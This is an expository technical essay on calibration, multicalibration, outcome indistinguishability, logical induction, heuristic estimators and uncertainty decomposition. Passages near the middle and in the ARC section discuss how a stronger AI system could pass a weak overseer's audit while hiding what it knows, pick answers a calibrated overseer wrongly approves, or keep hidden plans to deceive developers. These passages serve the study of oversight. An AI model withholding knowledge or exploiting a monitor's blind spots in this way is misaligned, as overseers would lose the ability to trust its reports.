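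Suppose a forecaster gives 100 percent to half of the 400 geography questions and 60 percent to the other half, and the answer is "yes" for 160 of the 200 questions in each half. The average forecast is 80 percent, which matches the overall frequency of "yes" answers, so the forecaster is multiaccurate on this group. It is not multicalibrated, because the frequency is also 80 percent within each half, where the forecasts were 100 and 60 percent.

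The original motive was fairness. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) describes a lender whose program correctly judges 99 percent of majority applicants but rejects everyone in a minority group. If the minority makes up 10 percent of applicants and 40 percent of them would repay, the program misjudges 40 percent of the minority, yet its overall error rate is under 5 percent.

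Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replaced the groups with auditors. They consider a predictor, meaning a program that gives each question $i$ a probability $\tilde p_i$ of "yes". An auditor receives a question together with an answer. The answer is either the real one, $o^*_i$, or a simulated one, $\tilde o_i$, which comes from tossing a coin that lands on "yes" with probability $\tilde p_i$. The auditor then accepts or rejects the pair. Accepting does not mean approving of the predictor, since all that matters is whether the auditor accepts real and simulated pairs equally often. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every auditor $A$ in a given class,

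$$\bigl|\Pr[A \text{ accepts } (i, o^*_i)] - \Pr[A \text{ accepts } (i, \tilde o_i)]\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the auditor's advantage. Suppose an auditor accepts a pair only if the question is about geography and the answer is "yes". It accepts 32 percent of the real pairs (320 out of 1,000). If the answers come from A's forecasts, it accepts 24 percent (60 percent of the 400 geography questions, or 240 out of 1,000). The advantage is 0.08, so A fails at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05.

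For an auditor of this kind, the advantage is the group's share of all questions multiplied by the error in the average forecast, here 40 percent times 20 points. Small groups therefore get little protection. A group with 1 percent of the questions cannot produce an advantage above 0.01, even if every forecast in it is completely wrong. Keeping the error in such a group below ten points would require setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.001.

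The choice of auditors determines how close the predictor must come to the truth. Hu and colleagues point out that if the class of auditors includes every possible one, the largest advantage equals the average distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities, so passing the audit means knowing those probabilities. They recommend choosing a smaller class that covers the mistakes one cares about. A self-driving car with too little training data to recognise everything on the road can still learn to satisfy auditors that check only for large obstructions.

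### What the auditor may see

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access and illustrate them with a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years.

- With no access to the program, the board sees patients' files, each with a real or simulated outcome.
- With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for each of those patients.
- With oracle access, it can ask for the program's prediction for any patient it likes, including invented ones.
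- With code access, it can read the program.

Satisfying auditors with no access is equivalent to being multiaccurate on a closely related collection of groups, and satisfying auditors with sample access is equivalent to being multicalibrated on such a collection. Translating between auditors and groups loses some precision, but deciding whether a question belongs to a group takes about as much computation as running the corresponding auditor.

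### At most 133 patches

The main theorem measures a program by its circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to build it. Suppose every auditor has size at most $s$ and has either no access or sample access. Then some predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$, meaning at most a constant times $s/\varepsilon^2$, satisfies all of them. This bound does not depend on the process that produces the real answers, which could be a series of coin tosses or a calculation that no computer could ever finish.

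The proof builds the predictor step by step. Start by forecasting 50 percent for every question. If no auditor has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, stop. Otherwise pick an auditor that does, and let $\Delta$ be its acceptance rate on real pairs minus its rate on simulated ones. Let $\delta(i)$ be 1 if this auditor accepts question $i$ only with the answer "yes", −1 if it accepts it only with "no", and 0 if the answer makes no difference. Then patch the predictor by changing every forecast from $p_i$ to

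$$p_i + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\,\delta(i),$$

replacing anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. Repeat until every auditor is satisfied.

Suppose we apply this to the 1,000 questions with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and two auditors, one that accepts every "yes" and one that accepts every "yes" to a geography question. The answer is "yes" for 60 percent of the real pairs and 50 percent of the simulated ones, so the first auditor has an advantage of 0.10. The first patch raises all the forecasts to 55 percent, which cuts that advantage to 0.05, the most allowed. The geography auditor now accepts 32 percent of real pairs and 22 percent of simulated ones, so the next patch raises the geography forecasts to 60 percent. Three more patches bring them to about 70 percent, and then neither auditor has an advantage above 0.05. The true frequencies are 80 percent for geography and about 47 percent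 for the rest, while the forecasts are about 70 and 55 percent. The remaining errors of about 10 and 8 points are too small for these auditors to detect at this $\varepsilon$.

To see why the procedure always stops, let $p^*_i$ be the true probability of "yes" for question $i$, which is simply 0 or 1 if the answer is fixed. Consider the average squared distance between $p^*_i$ and $p_i$. The auditor's verdict depends on the answer only where $\delta(i)$ is not zero, and a short calculation gives $\Delta = \mathbb{E}[(p^*_i-p_i)\,\delta(i)]$. The patch therefore reduces the squared distance by at least

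$$\Delta\cdot\mathbb{E}[(p^*_i-p_i)\,\delta(i)] - \tfrac{\Delta^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(i)^2] \;\ge\; \Delta^2-\tfrac{\Delta^2}{4} \;=\; \tfrac34\Delta^2 \;>\; \tfrac34\varepsilon^2.$$

Cutting the forecasts off at 0 and 1 never increases their squared distance from the true probabilities, because those lie in that range. A forecast of 50 percent is at most 0.5 from the true probability, so the squared distance starts at 0.25 or less, and it cannot fall below zero. The number of patches is therefore less than $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$, or at most 133 for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. The argument uses the true probabilities, but nobody has to know them for the bound to hold.

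The predictor's size depends on the number of patches. Each patch adds some arithmetic and two copies of an auditor's circuit, one that receives "yes" and one that receives "no". If the arithmetic takes no more gates than an auditor does, a patch adds at most $3s$ gates. Ignoring rounding, the finished predictor has about $s/\varepsilon^2$ gates, or about 400 times as many as an auditor when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05.

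This is consistent with Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test, which an ignorant forecaster could pass only with enormous computing power. Their test applies to a long list of outcomes together, while each of these auditors judges a single yes/no answer.

Stricter definitions require larger predictors. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), Dwork and Tankala compare predictors by how many auditor circuits they contain. A predictor that is multiaccurate and also calibrated overall needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ circuits. The known construction for a strict form of multicalibration, which limits the error separately at almost every forecast value, uses about $1/\varepsilon^4$. Ignoring constant factors, that is 400 circuits compared with 160,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Several recent papers, including theirs, have found that the weaker combination is enough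 for results that earlier proofs derived from multicalibration.

### Labels that only look random

Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the predictor needs no patches. Each question has a fixed answer, half of them "yes" and half "no", but no efficient observer can guess the answers much better than chance. A keyed cryptographic function can generate answers like this. Anyone with the secret key can compute them quickly, but they look like coin tosses to any efficient program without it.

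A predictor that always outputs a probability of one half satisfies every auditor without the key. Its Brier score is 0.25, and it would get half the answers right by guessing, whereas someone with the key would score 0 and get them all right. Unlike the calibrated model in the encryption example, which gave false decryptions, this predictor reports its uncertainty.

The paper gives two interpretations of this result. For observers with limited computing power, "one half" is the best possible description of these labels. But the description is wrong, and the theorem shows that one can learn "an *incorrect* model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection".

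The example works only if no auditor has the key. An auditor with the key built into its circuit could accept exactly those pairs whose answer matches the keyed function. It would accept every real pair and half of the simulated ones, an advantage of 0.5. If the class contains every circuit of size $s$, and the keyed function fits into slightly fewer than $s$ gates, then one of the auditors has the key and "one half" fails. The theorem still holds, because a patch can copy that auditor's circuit, including the key, into the predictor. A small predictor therefore exists, but building it would require finding the right circuit among all those of that size, which amounts to breaking the cipher.

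### Finding the predictor

Even without a cipher, building a predictor requires labelled examples to measure how often each auditor accepts real pairs. It also requires searching for an auditor whose advantage is too large.

All the auditors can share examples, so the number needed for one patch grows only with the logarithm of the number of auditors, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. The simplest method draws new examples for every patch, so the total is about that logarithm divided by $\varepsilon^4$. For a million auditors and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, this is two or three million labelled examples, ignoring constant factors. More sophisticated methods reuse examples and need fewer.

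If we assume nothing about the true probabilities, the number of examples needed depends only on the set of auditors. Hu and colleagues showed that it depends on the auditors' fat-shattering dimension, which is roughly the size of the largest set of questions they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. If the auditors are all the circuits of size $s$, the logarithm of the number of circuits grows only slightly faster than $s$, so the number of labelled examples that is sufficient grows at about the same rate.

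Researchers worked out the exact rate for multicalibration only in 2026. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the error as the worst group's total gap between forecast and observed frequency, weighted by how often each forecast occurs. Keeping this error below $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled examples, compared with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ for plain calibration. For an error of five percentage points, that is 8,000 examples compared with 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The original 2018 algorithm needed about $1/\varepsilon^7$, or over a billion.

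The difference disappears if the number of groups stays fixed while $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With three groups, for example, every question falls into one of at most eight combinations of groups, and estimating the share of "yes" answers in each combination again takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. However, the number of combinations doubles with every new group and passes a million at twenty groups.

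The proof that $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples are necessary places the questions at about $1/\varepsilon$ points along a line, with the probability of "yes" rising from one end to the other. It then chooses a small number of groups such that any multicalibrated predictor must be close to the true probability at most points. A learner can therefore satisfy auditors who check these groups only by learning the probabilities themselves. Forecaster A's shortcut of reporting an average no longer works, even though nothing in the example is secret or hard to compute.

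The rate for multicalibration is still $1/\varepsilon^3$ when an opponent chooses the outcomes. But plain calibration becomes harder, because no method can then achieve the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate that is enough for a fixed pool of questions.

The number of labelled examples needed rises further if forecasts must describe more than a single probability or average. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) studies forecasts of linked quantities, such as an average and then the spread around it, where each can be checked only once the previous ones are known. Two linked quantities take about $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples and three take about $1/\varepsilon^5$. For an error of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 160,000 and 3.2 million examples.

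Finding a violated group can be harder than collecting the labels. One can try a million auditors one by one, but there are too many circuits with a few thousand gates to try them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that finding a violated group is as hard as agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that fits the data nearly as well as the best rule in a class when no rule fits perfectly. Computer scientists believe that agnostic learning is infeasible for many classes of rules. Conversely, if a class of groups has an efficient agnostic learner, one can use it to build a multicalibrated predictor efficiently.

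Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, found similar obstacles when each question has $k$ possible answers, even without groups. Under the strictest definition, the number of examples needed just to tell a perfectly calibrated predictor from a badly calibrated one grows exponentially with $k$. Checking each answer separately is easy but misses important errors. For example, a program that labels photographs may give calibrated probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" while their sum is a poor forecast of "cat or dog".

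They propose an intermediate definition that covers every such combination of answers. An auditor can check it in time $k^{O(1/\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error. This is polynomial in $k$ for a fixed $\alpha$, but it can still be far too slow. If the constant hidden in the exponent were 1, checking a thousand possible answers with a permitted error of 0.1 would take $10^{30}$ steps. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can check this definition in time polynomial in both $k$ and $1/\alpha$.

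### When the auditor can ask questions

The predictor can remain small as long as the auditors see only its forecasts for the questions in front of them. If they may also ask for forecasts on questions of their own choice, the procedure still stops after the same number of patches, but each patch becomes much larger. It has to contain an auditor's circuit, and that circuit now needs a working copy of the current predictor for every query. With $q$ queries, each patch multiplies the predictor's size by about $2q+1$, and Dwork and colleagues arrive at a bound of

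$$s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

Ten queries and 133 patches would multiply the size by more than $10^{175}$. The bound is even larger for auditors that read the code. If their size may grow polynomially with the length of the code, the exponent itself grows exponentially with $1/\varepsilon^2$. Neither bound depends on how complex the real process is, but no one could build predictors of these sizes.

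These are upper bounds, so smaller predictors might still be possible. The paper shows that there is a limit to how small they can be, assuming that counting cliques, a well-studied problem, is as hard as it seems. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all connected to one another. The best known methods for counting cliques of $k$ points take time that grows as the number of points in the network raised to a power proportional to $k$.

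The proof constructs a pool of questions about triangles, cliques of four, cliques of five and so on up to some size $k$. An auditor can count the cliques of four by going through the points one at a time, counting the triangles among each point's neighbours, adding up the results and dividing by four. Counting those triangles directly would be slow, but the auditor can ask the predictor for the counts. A predictor that satisfies the triangle auditor must answer nearly all triangle questions correctly, and the auditor for cliques of four can correct the remaining errors by asking several related questions chosen at random. So the predictor must also be right about cliques of four, which lets another auditor check cliques of five, and so on.

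If $d$ is the number of points in the network, each auditor runs in time roughly $d^3$. The predictor needs time of about $d^{\alpha k}$ for some constant $\alpha$, and the argument works with $\varepsilon = 1/(100k)$. Because the predictor's exponent grows with $k$ and the auditors' does not, no fixed polynomial in the auditors' size and $1/\varepsilon$ can bound the predictor's running time. The same holds for auditors that have the predictor's code, since they can run it to answer their own queries.

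A second proof relies on the weaker assumption that some problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory have no fast randomised algorithm. However, it requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink as the questions get longer, and it uses outcomes that may take exponential time to generate.

The paper uses these results to argue that if courts rely on programs to predict risk, auditors should be able to query those programs, not just see their past predictions. The clique example is also encouraging for a weak overseer, because the auditors force the predictor to be right about counts they could never compute themselves. This works because each hard question breaks down into easier ones that the predictor must also answer, but many questions can't be broken down this way.

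### A predictor larger than its auditors

With no access or sample access, the predictor's size depends on the auditors, not the world, but in the patching construction it is always larger than they are. Dwork and Tankala review several arguments that this is unavoidable. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, who had proved an early version of the theorem, gave one in 2009. A circuit somewhat larger than the predictor can compute certain labels that no circuit of the predictor's size can match much better than chance, so an auditor that computes those labels will catch any predictor of that size. Later work showed that a construction that uses the auditors as black boxes must call them on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, so no such construction can do much better than the patching procedure.

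Dwork and Tankala found that if the labels are fixed first, there is always some size $s$ at which a predictor satisfies auditors much larger than itself, for example of size $s^{100}$. They call such a predictor a supersimulator. The counterexample does not rule this out, because its labels are chosen after the predictor's size, to be slightly too hard for a predictor of that size.

This is again because the squared distance can fall only so many times. If a predictor fails against a much larger auditor, we patch it with that auditor's circuit, which makes the predictor much larger and reduces the squared distance by at least $\tfrac34\varepsilon^2$. We then test it against auditors that are much larger still. The predictor can fail only about $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ times, so it must eventually pass.

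The exception has little practical value for an overseer. If the questions are $n$ bits long and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the paper shows that the right size is between $n$ and $n^{10^{300}}$, and that size depends on the labels. A related result is closer to practice. According to *Supersimulators* (2025), an earlier paper by Dwork and Tankala, other researchers have shown that a neural network with the lowest possible squared error for its size is automatically multicalibrated, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. The result assumes that training finds the best network of that size.

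The sizes matter because an overseer may be the auditor or the one being audited. Suppose first that it audits the forecasts of a stronger system. If the overseer has size $s$, a predictor of about $400s$ gates can satisfy it at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. The stronger system may know far more than such a predictor and still pass with equally vague forecasts. For example, it could hold the key to the random-looking labels and report "one half" every time. The audit would show that the forecasts are calibrated as far as the overseer can check, but not that the system has reported what it knows.

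Suppose the overseer is the predictor and estimates whether the stronger system's answers are correct. By the theorem, an overseer with $S$ gates can satisfy auditors of up to about $\varepsilon^2 S$ gates, which is one four-hundredth of its own size when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The stronger system is far larger than that. If it can choose which answers to submit, it can look for those to which the overseer assigns too high a probability, and an overseer that was calibrated on an ordinary sample of answers will then approve too many wrong ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses a close relative of the theorem to calculate how large a predictor must be to withstand such an opponent. With the patching construction, the predictor would have to be larger than the opponent, and a weak overseer is not.

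## Probabilities for mathematical statements not yet settled

The digit of π at decimal place $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is a fixed number, but no computer could ever reach it with known methods. Someone asked how likely it is to be a 7 can sensibly answer 10 percent, and give the same answer for each of the other nine digits. They can do this without computing the digit, just by noticing that all ten digits turn up about equally often in the places people have computed.

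Standard probability theory does not allow this answer, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction*. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability make the second at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. That fact follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, a similar argument makes the probability zero. Unlike real reasoners, such a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

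The uncertainty about the digit of π is logical uncertainty, which thinking for long enough would settle. No amount of thinking would show how a coin tossed out of sight had landed. One could apply the rule about implications only to those that somebody has proved, but this leaves open which probabilities to use in the meantime, and why 10 percent is a better answer for the digit than 5 percent.

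### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues use an imaginary stock market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Each statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and its price on day $n$ is the statement's probability on that day, $P_n$. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems and adds them to a public list. For example, by day $n$ the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

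The traders are computer programs. On day $n$, each receives the history of prices and decides what to buy and sell, in time at most polynomial in $n$. Each way of calling statements true or false that is logically consistent with the list so far gives a value for a trader's shares that day. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it can gain without bound while risking only a bounded amount. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

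Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the proof is on the list, every new share brings a certain profit of 50 cents, and the trader has risked only the money it spent before then. Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If the list shows that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares sell for 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost five dollars in total and are worth at least ten dollars.

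The criterion relaxes the standard set by an older argument for the laws of probability, which holds that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from anyone whose odds break those laws. That standard is too strict, because a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the bettor doesn't can also make a sure profit. Limiting the bookmakers, here called traders, to polynomial time removes this problem. The traders are much like the auditors of limited power in the previous section, but they learn the outcomes only when the proofs arrive.

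The paper also gives an algorithm that finds suitable prices. Each day it admits one more trader from a list of all polynomial-time traders, and it gives each a budget. It combines their orders into those of a single large trader, with less weight on traders further down the list, and then searches for prices at which this large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Without that rule, traders could buy the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so no price would balance the market. With continuous orders, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

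### What the prices get right

Suppose an efficient program can write out a sequence of statements $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$, all of them theorems. Then

$$P_n(\varphi_n) \to 1,$$

even if the proof of $\varphi_n$ appears long after day $n$. Take a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. One can prove it for any single input by running the program, perhaps for centuries. The market's price for "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" nevertheless gets close to one dollar by day $n$, once $n$ is large enough. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these shares at a discount, waiting for each proof before buying again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

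This theorem requires every statement in the sequence to be true, so it does not cover the digits of π. Let $\varphi_n$ now be the statement that a certain digit of π is a 7, with the position of the digit growing extremely fast as $n$ increases. A second theorem applies if an efficient program can write out the statements, each one has a proof or a disproof, and their truth looks random. To define "looks random", let $t_i$ be 1 if $\varphi_i$ is true and 0 otherwise. Choose weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite, using any efficient program whose choices depend continuously on the prices so far. The statements look random with frequency $p$ if, for every such choice,

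$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i t_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} \to p.$$

In other words, no efficient method can pick out infinitely many of these statements that are true more or less often than the rest. Under these conditions, $P_n(\varphi_n)$ approaches $p$. An estimate of 10 percent is better than 5 percent because, if the price kept returning to 5 cents, a trader could buy at that price and about one share in ten would pay a dollar. The trader limits its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share. For π, the argument depends on the assumption that no efficient method predicts these digits.

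The calibration theorem also requires that an efficient program can write out the statements and that each has a proof or a disproof. Suppose infinitely many of them have a price between 70 and 80 cents on their own day. If the share of these that are true approaches a limit, that limit lies between 70 and 80 percent. Otherwise, the share comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

In the second case, correct prices can look very badly calibrated. Suppose statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each cluster repeats a single claim, that a particular remote digit of π is even, with a different digit for each cluster. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement. But the tenth cluster contains a billion statements, about 90 percent of all those so far. After it, the share of true statements is either at least 90 percent or at most about 10 percent, and later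 clusters can swing it back.

A stronger guarantee applies to any efficient selection of statements for which a polynomial-time program can work out each answer before the next forecast is due. The average difference between price and truth then shrinks to zero, even if the frequency of true statements never settles. Like Foster and Vohra's rain forecaster, the market needs feedback on its earlier forecasts.

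### The cost of finding every pattern

Assigning a 10 percent probability to each possible value of an unknown digit of π takes almost no computation. A logical inductor has a much harder task, because its probabilities must eventually reflect every pattern that an efficient program could profit from by betting against it. The algorithm isn't told which patterns to look for, so it finds them by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its runtime "abysmal".

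The other problem is that the guarantees hold only in the limit, which a faster computer would not change. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one day of bad prices.

It isn't even possible to compute, in general, when the prices will become accurate. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any $\varepsilon > 0$, a day after which the price must stay above $1-\varepsilon$ if the statement is a theorem. Then one could decide whether a statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the statement is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below one dollar, so for some small $\varepsilon$ the price will be below $1-\varepsilon$ after the computed day. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program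 can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they never intended the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which no computer can run but whose basic idea of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now commonplace in machine learning. A practical version might use only very fast traders in a narrow field and settle for approximate prices. They left open the empirical question of whether this would work. The reply reasonably defends logical induction as a definition of good reasoning, but it gives no reason to think that such reasoning takes little computation.

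### The best forecast within a time limit

Logical induction limits the computing time of the traders but not of the forecaster. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, limits the forecaster too. The paper begins with a bet about the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829. A friend who is no better at mental arithmetic than you offers ten to one that the number isn't prime. About 6 percent of numbers this size are prime. You can quickly see that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance by a factor of $2 \times \tfrac32 \times \tfrac54$, to about 24 percent. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22.) At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 9 percent. You take it and lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

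To make this precise, Kosoy considers a source of random yes/no questions of growing size $k$. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $x$ is "yes" and 0 otherwise. A polynomial-time forecaster $P$ is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time forecaster $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $k$. (Kosoy also allows other error terms.) So no efficient forecaster can have a noticeably better Brier score. The licence plate is only an analogy for this, since efficient programs can test whether a number is prime. Random-looking labels like those in the previous section are a better example: under standard cryptographic assumptions, a constant forecast of one half is optimal for them.

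Optimal forecasts behave much like ordinary probabilities. If two statements can't both be true, the forecast that one of them is true is roughly the sum of their separate forecasts. Under some technical conditions, the forecasts are also calibrated, because otherwise a program could lower its Brier score by shifting all the forecasts in a biased range. If a share $\alpha$ of the questions get forecasts in some range, the frequency of "yes" among them lies within $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$ of that range. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and the range contains the forecasts for 1 percent of the questions, the frequency can be up to ten percentage points outside the range.

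An optimal forecaster answers quickly once someone has found it. Kosoy proves that, under a looser error term, one exists for every source of questions if the forecaster may start with a short piece of advice. Without advice, some sources have no optimal forecaster. The advice is the best short program for the given source. Finding it may take an enormous amount of computation, and for some sources no program can find it.

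The search is possible if one can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. The forecaster then tries every program up to a certain length on a sample of these questions and uses the one with the lowest squared error. This takes polynomial time, but it requires a lot of computation even when the programs are very short. If each program may run for a million steps, Kosoy's construction tests about a million programs of at most 19 bits (less than three characters of ordinary text) on 130,321 examples each, which takes about $10^{17}$ steps in total.

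### Estimates that arguments can overturn

The estimate for the licence plate came from an argument, and another argument could overturn it. If someone points out that 271 divides the number, the estimate falls from 24 percent to zero. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a general procedure that works like this, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess that further arguments may change. Its guiding principle is to treat two quantities as independent until somebody gives a reason not to.

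Mathematicians have long made estimates like this. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave in 1971, more than twenty years before the theorem was proved. It is difficult to write down rules for such arguments. The main problem Christiano and colleagues left open is to find an estimator that accepts convincing arguments but not spurious ones.

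The three wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the safety of advanced AI. ARC wants to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Running the model on random inputs is a poor way to make this estimate, because catastrophes may be extremely rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Without that knowledge, they would need about $10^{18}$ samples.

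ARC's main conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is more modest. Under this principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling, in about the same time and without relying on random samples. With $N$ random runs, the expected squared error of the average is the variance of the outputs divided by $N$. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input and outputs 1 on about 49 percent of inputs. It takes about 10,000 random runs to distinguish this from 50 percent. If the explanation is that only the first ten bits matter, running the circuit once for each of their 1,024 settings gives the exact figure.

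A proof of this principle would answer part of the objection about finite time, because it would cover every computing budget and not just the limit. So far ARC has results for special cases. In 2025 it found methods that match sampling on several problems with random inputs, such as estimating the permanent of a random matrix. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that outperforms sampling for MLPs, a simple kind of layered neural network, when the layers are wide and the weights are random. The paper leaves open whether a method can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the estimate must be very precise. It also describes trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety, as a key challenge.

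Building the explanation also takes computation. ARC hopes that a program can build it while the network trains, in about the time that training takes. A critic in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that such a program would explain the right things. It would have to cover a model's hidden plans to deceive its developers, even though these don't affect its performance in training, without spending effort on countless other details that don't affect it either. Someone at ARC replied that the organisation's answers in 2026 were much clearer than a year earlier, but conceded that the critic might not find them more comforting.

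### The choice of reference class

The licence plate's number belongs to many classes. Primes make up about 6 percent of numbers of its size, about 24 percent of those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 0 percent of multiples of 271 larger than 271 itself. Each of these figures is a calibrated forecast for its class, so we can't use calibration to choose among them.

Kosoy treats the source of questions as part of the problem, since a forecaster is optimal only for a particular source. Any two optimal forecasters for the same source nearly agree on average, but forecasters for different sources may disagree. This approach works for licence plates but is much less helpful for a statement such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", which has no obvious source. Kosoy doubts that such statements have meaningful probabilities, partly because nobody knows how long a bet on one would take to settle.

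Logical induction avoids choosing a reference class. Its probabilities must eventually fit every pattern that an efficient program can detect, so a class with a different frequency will affect them if such a program can recognise its members. This is a good answer in the limit, but on any given day nobody can say which patterns the probabilities already reflect, and a person with one conjecture in mind has to use that day's probability.

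Heuristic estimators use arguments instead of classes, but they face a form of the same difficulty, because someone who presents only one side's arguments might move the estimate a long way.

### Good estimates and lucky ones

A person who gave the licence plate no chance of being prime would have had a perfect Brier score of 0, while the careful estimate of 24 percent scores about 0.06. For rare events, careless guesses do well even on average. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a lock that opens on a single combination. If one combination in a million opens it, a guess of zero for that share has a squared error of $10^{-12}$. Estimating the share by trying a thousand random combinations gives an expected squared error of about $10^{-9}$, a thousand times worse. But the guess of zero takes no work and would be the same for a lock that never opens, so an overseer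 would learn nothing from such a guess about whether a model ever does something catastrophic.

Kosoy, like Garrabrant and colleagues, deals with luck by judging a forecaster on many questions. A forecaster can guess one number correctly by luck, but it can't keep doing so for an endless supply of numbers it has no way of predicting. This approach doesn't help with a single important estimate, or with events so rare that answering zero is nearly always right.

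ARC judges how an estimator reaches its answer. Suppose an argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, and the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Treating those inputs as a random sample would give an estimate of 1. ARC wants its estimator to use the observed outputs for those hundred inputs and keep the estimate of 0 for all the others until it gets an explanation for the 1s. An explanation could state the right average without accounting for it, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

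Heuristic estimates lack the certainty of a proof, but they can be more informative. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the two on a small model trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the lower bounds researchers had proved.

Two gaps remain in ARC's reply. ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, its term for one that follows from a network's structure, so researchers still have to judge this case by case. The reply also assumes that good explanations exist. ARC conjectures, roughly, that if a circuit has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit, some short explanation lets an efficient program distinguish the circuit from nearly all random ones. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence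 Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version for neural networks. It identifies conditions under which networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs, so that a striking pattern in the outputs would be a coincidence.

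## Telling one's own ignorance from chance

A forecaster can reasonably give a 50 percent chance both to a coin landing heads and to the 2,506th digit of π being even. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that no further context or training data would let a language model predict the coin better.

The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the process itself and more information does not reduce it. The uncertainty about the digit is epistemic. It comes from what the forecaster doesn't know, and information, computation or a better-informed judge can remove it.

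### Why one answer per question is not enough

Suppose a program gives 1,000 X-ray scans a 50 percent chance of needing a cast. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes two situations in which this forecast is calibrated. In one, every scan is so ambiguous that a doctor is as likely to order a cast as not. In the other, 500 scans clearly call for a cast and 500 clearly don't, but the program can't tell them apart.

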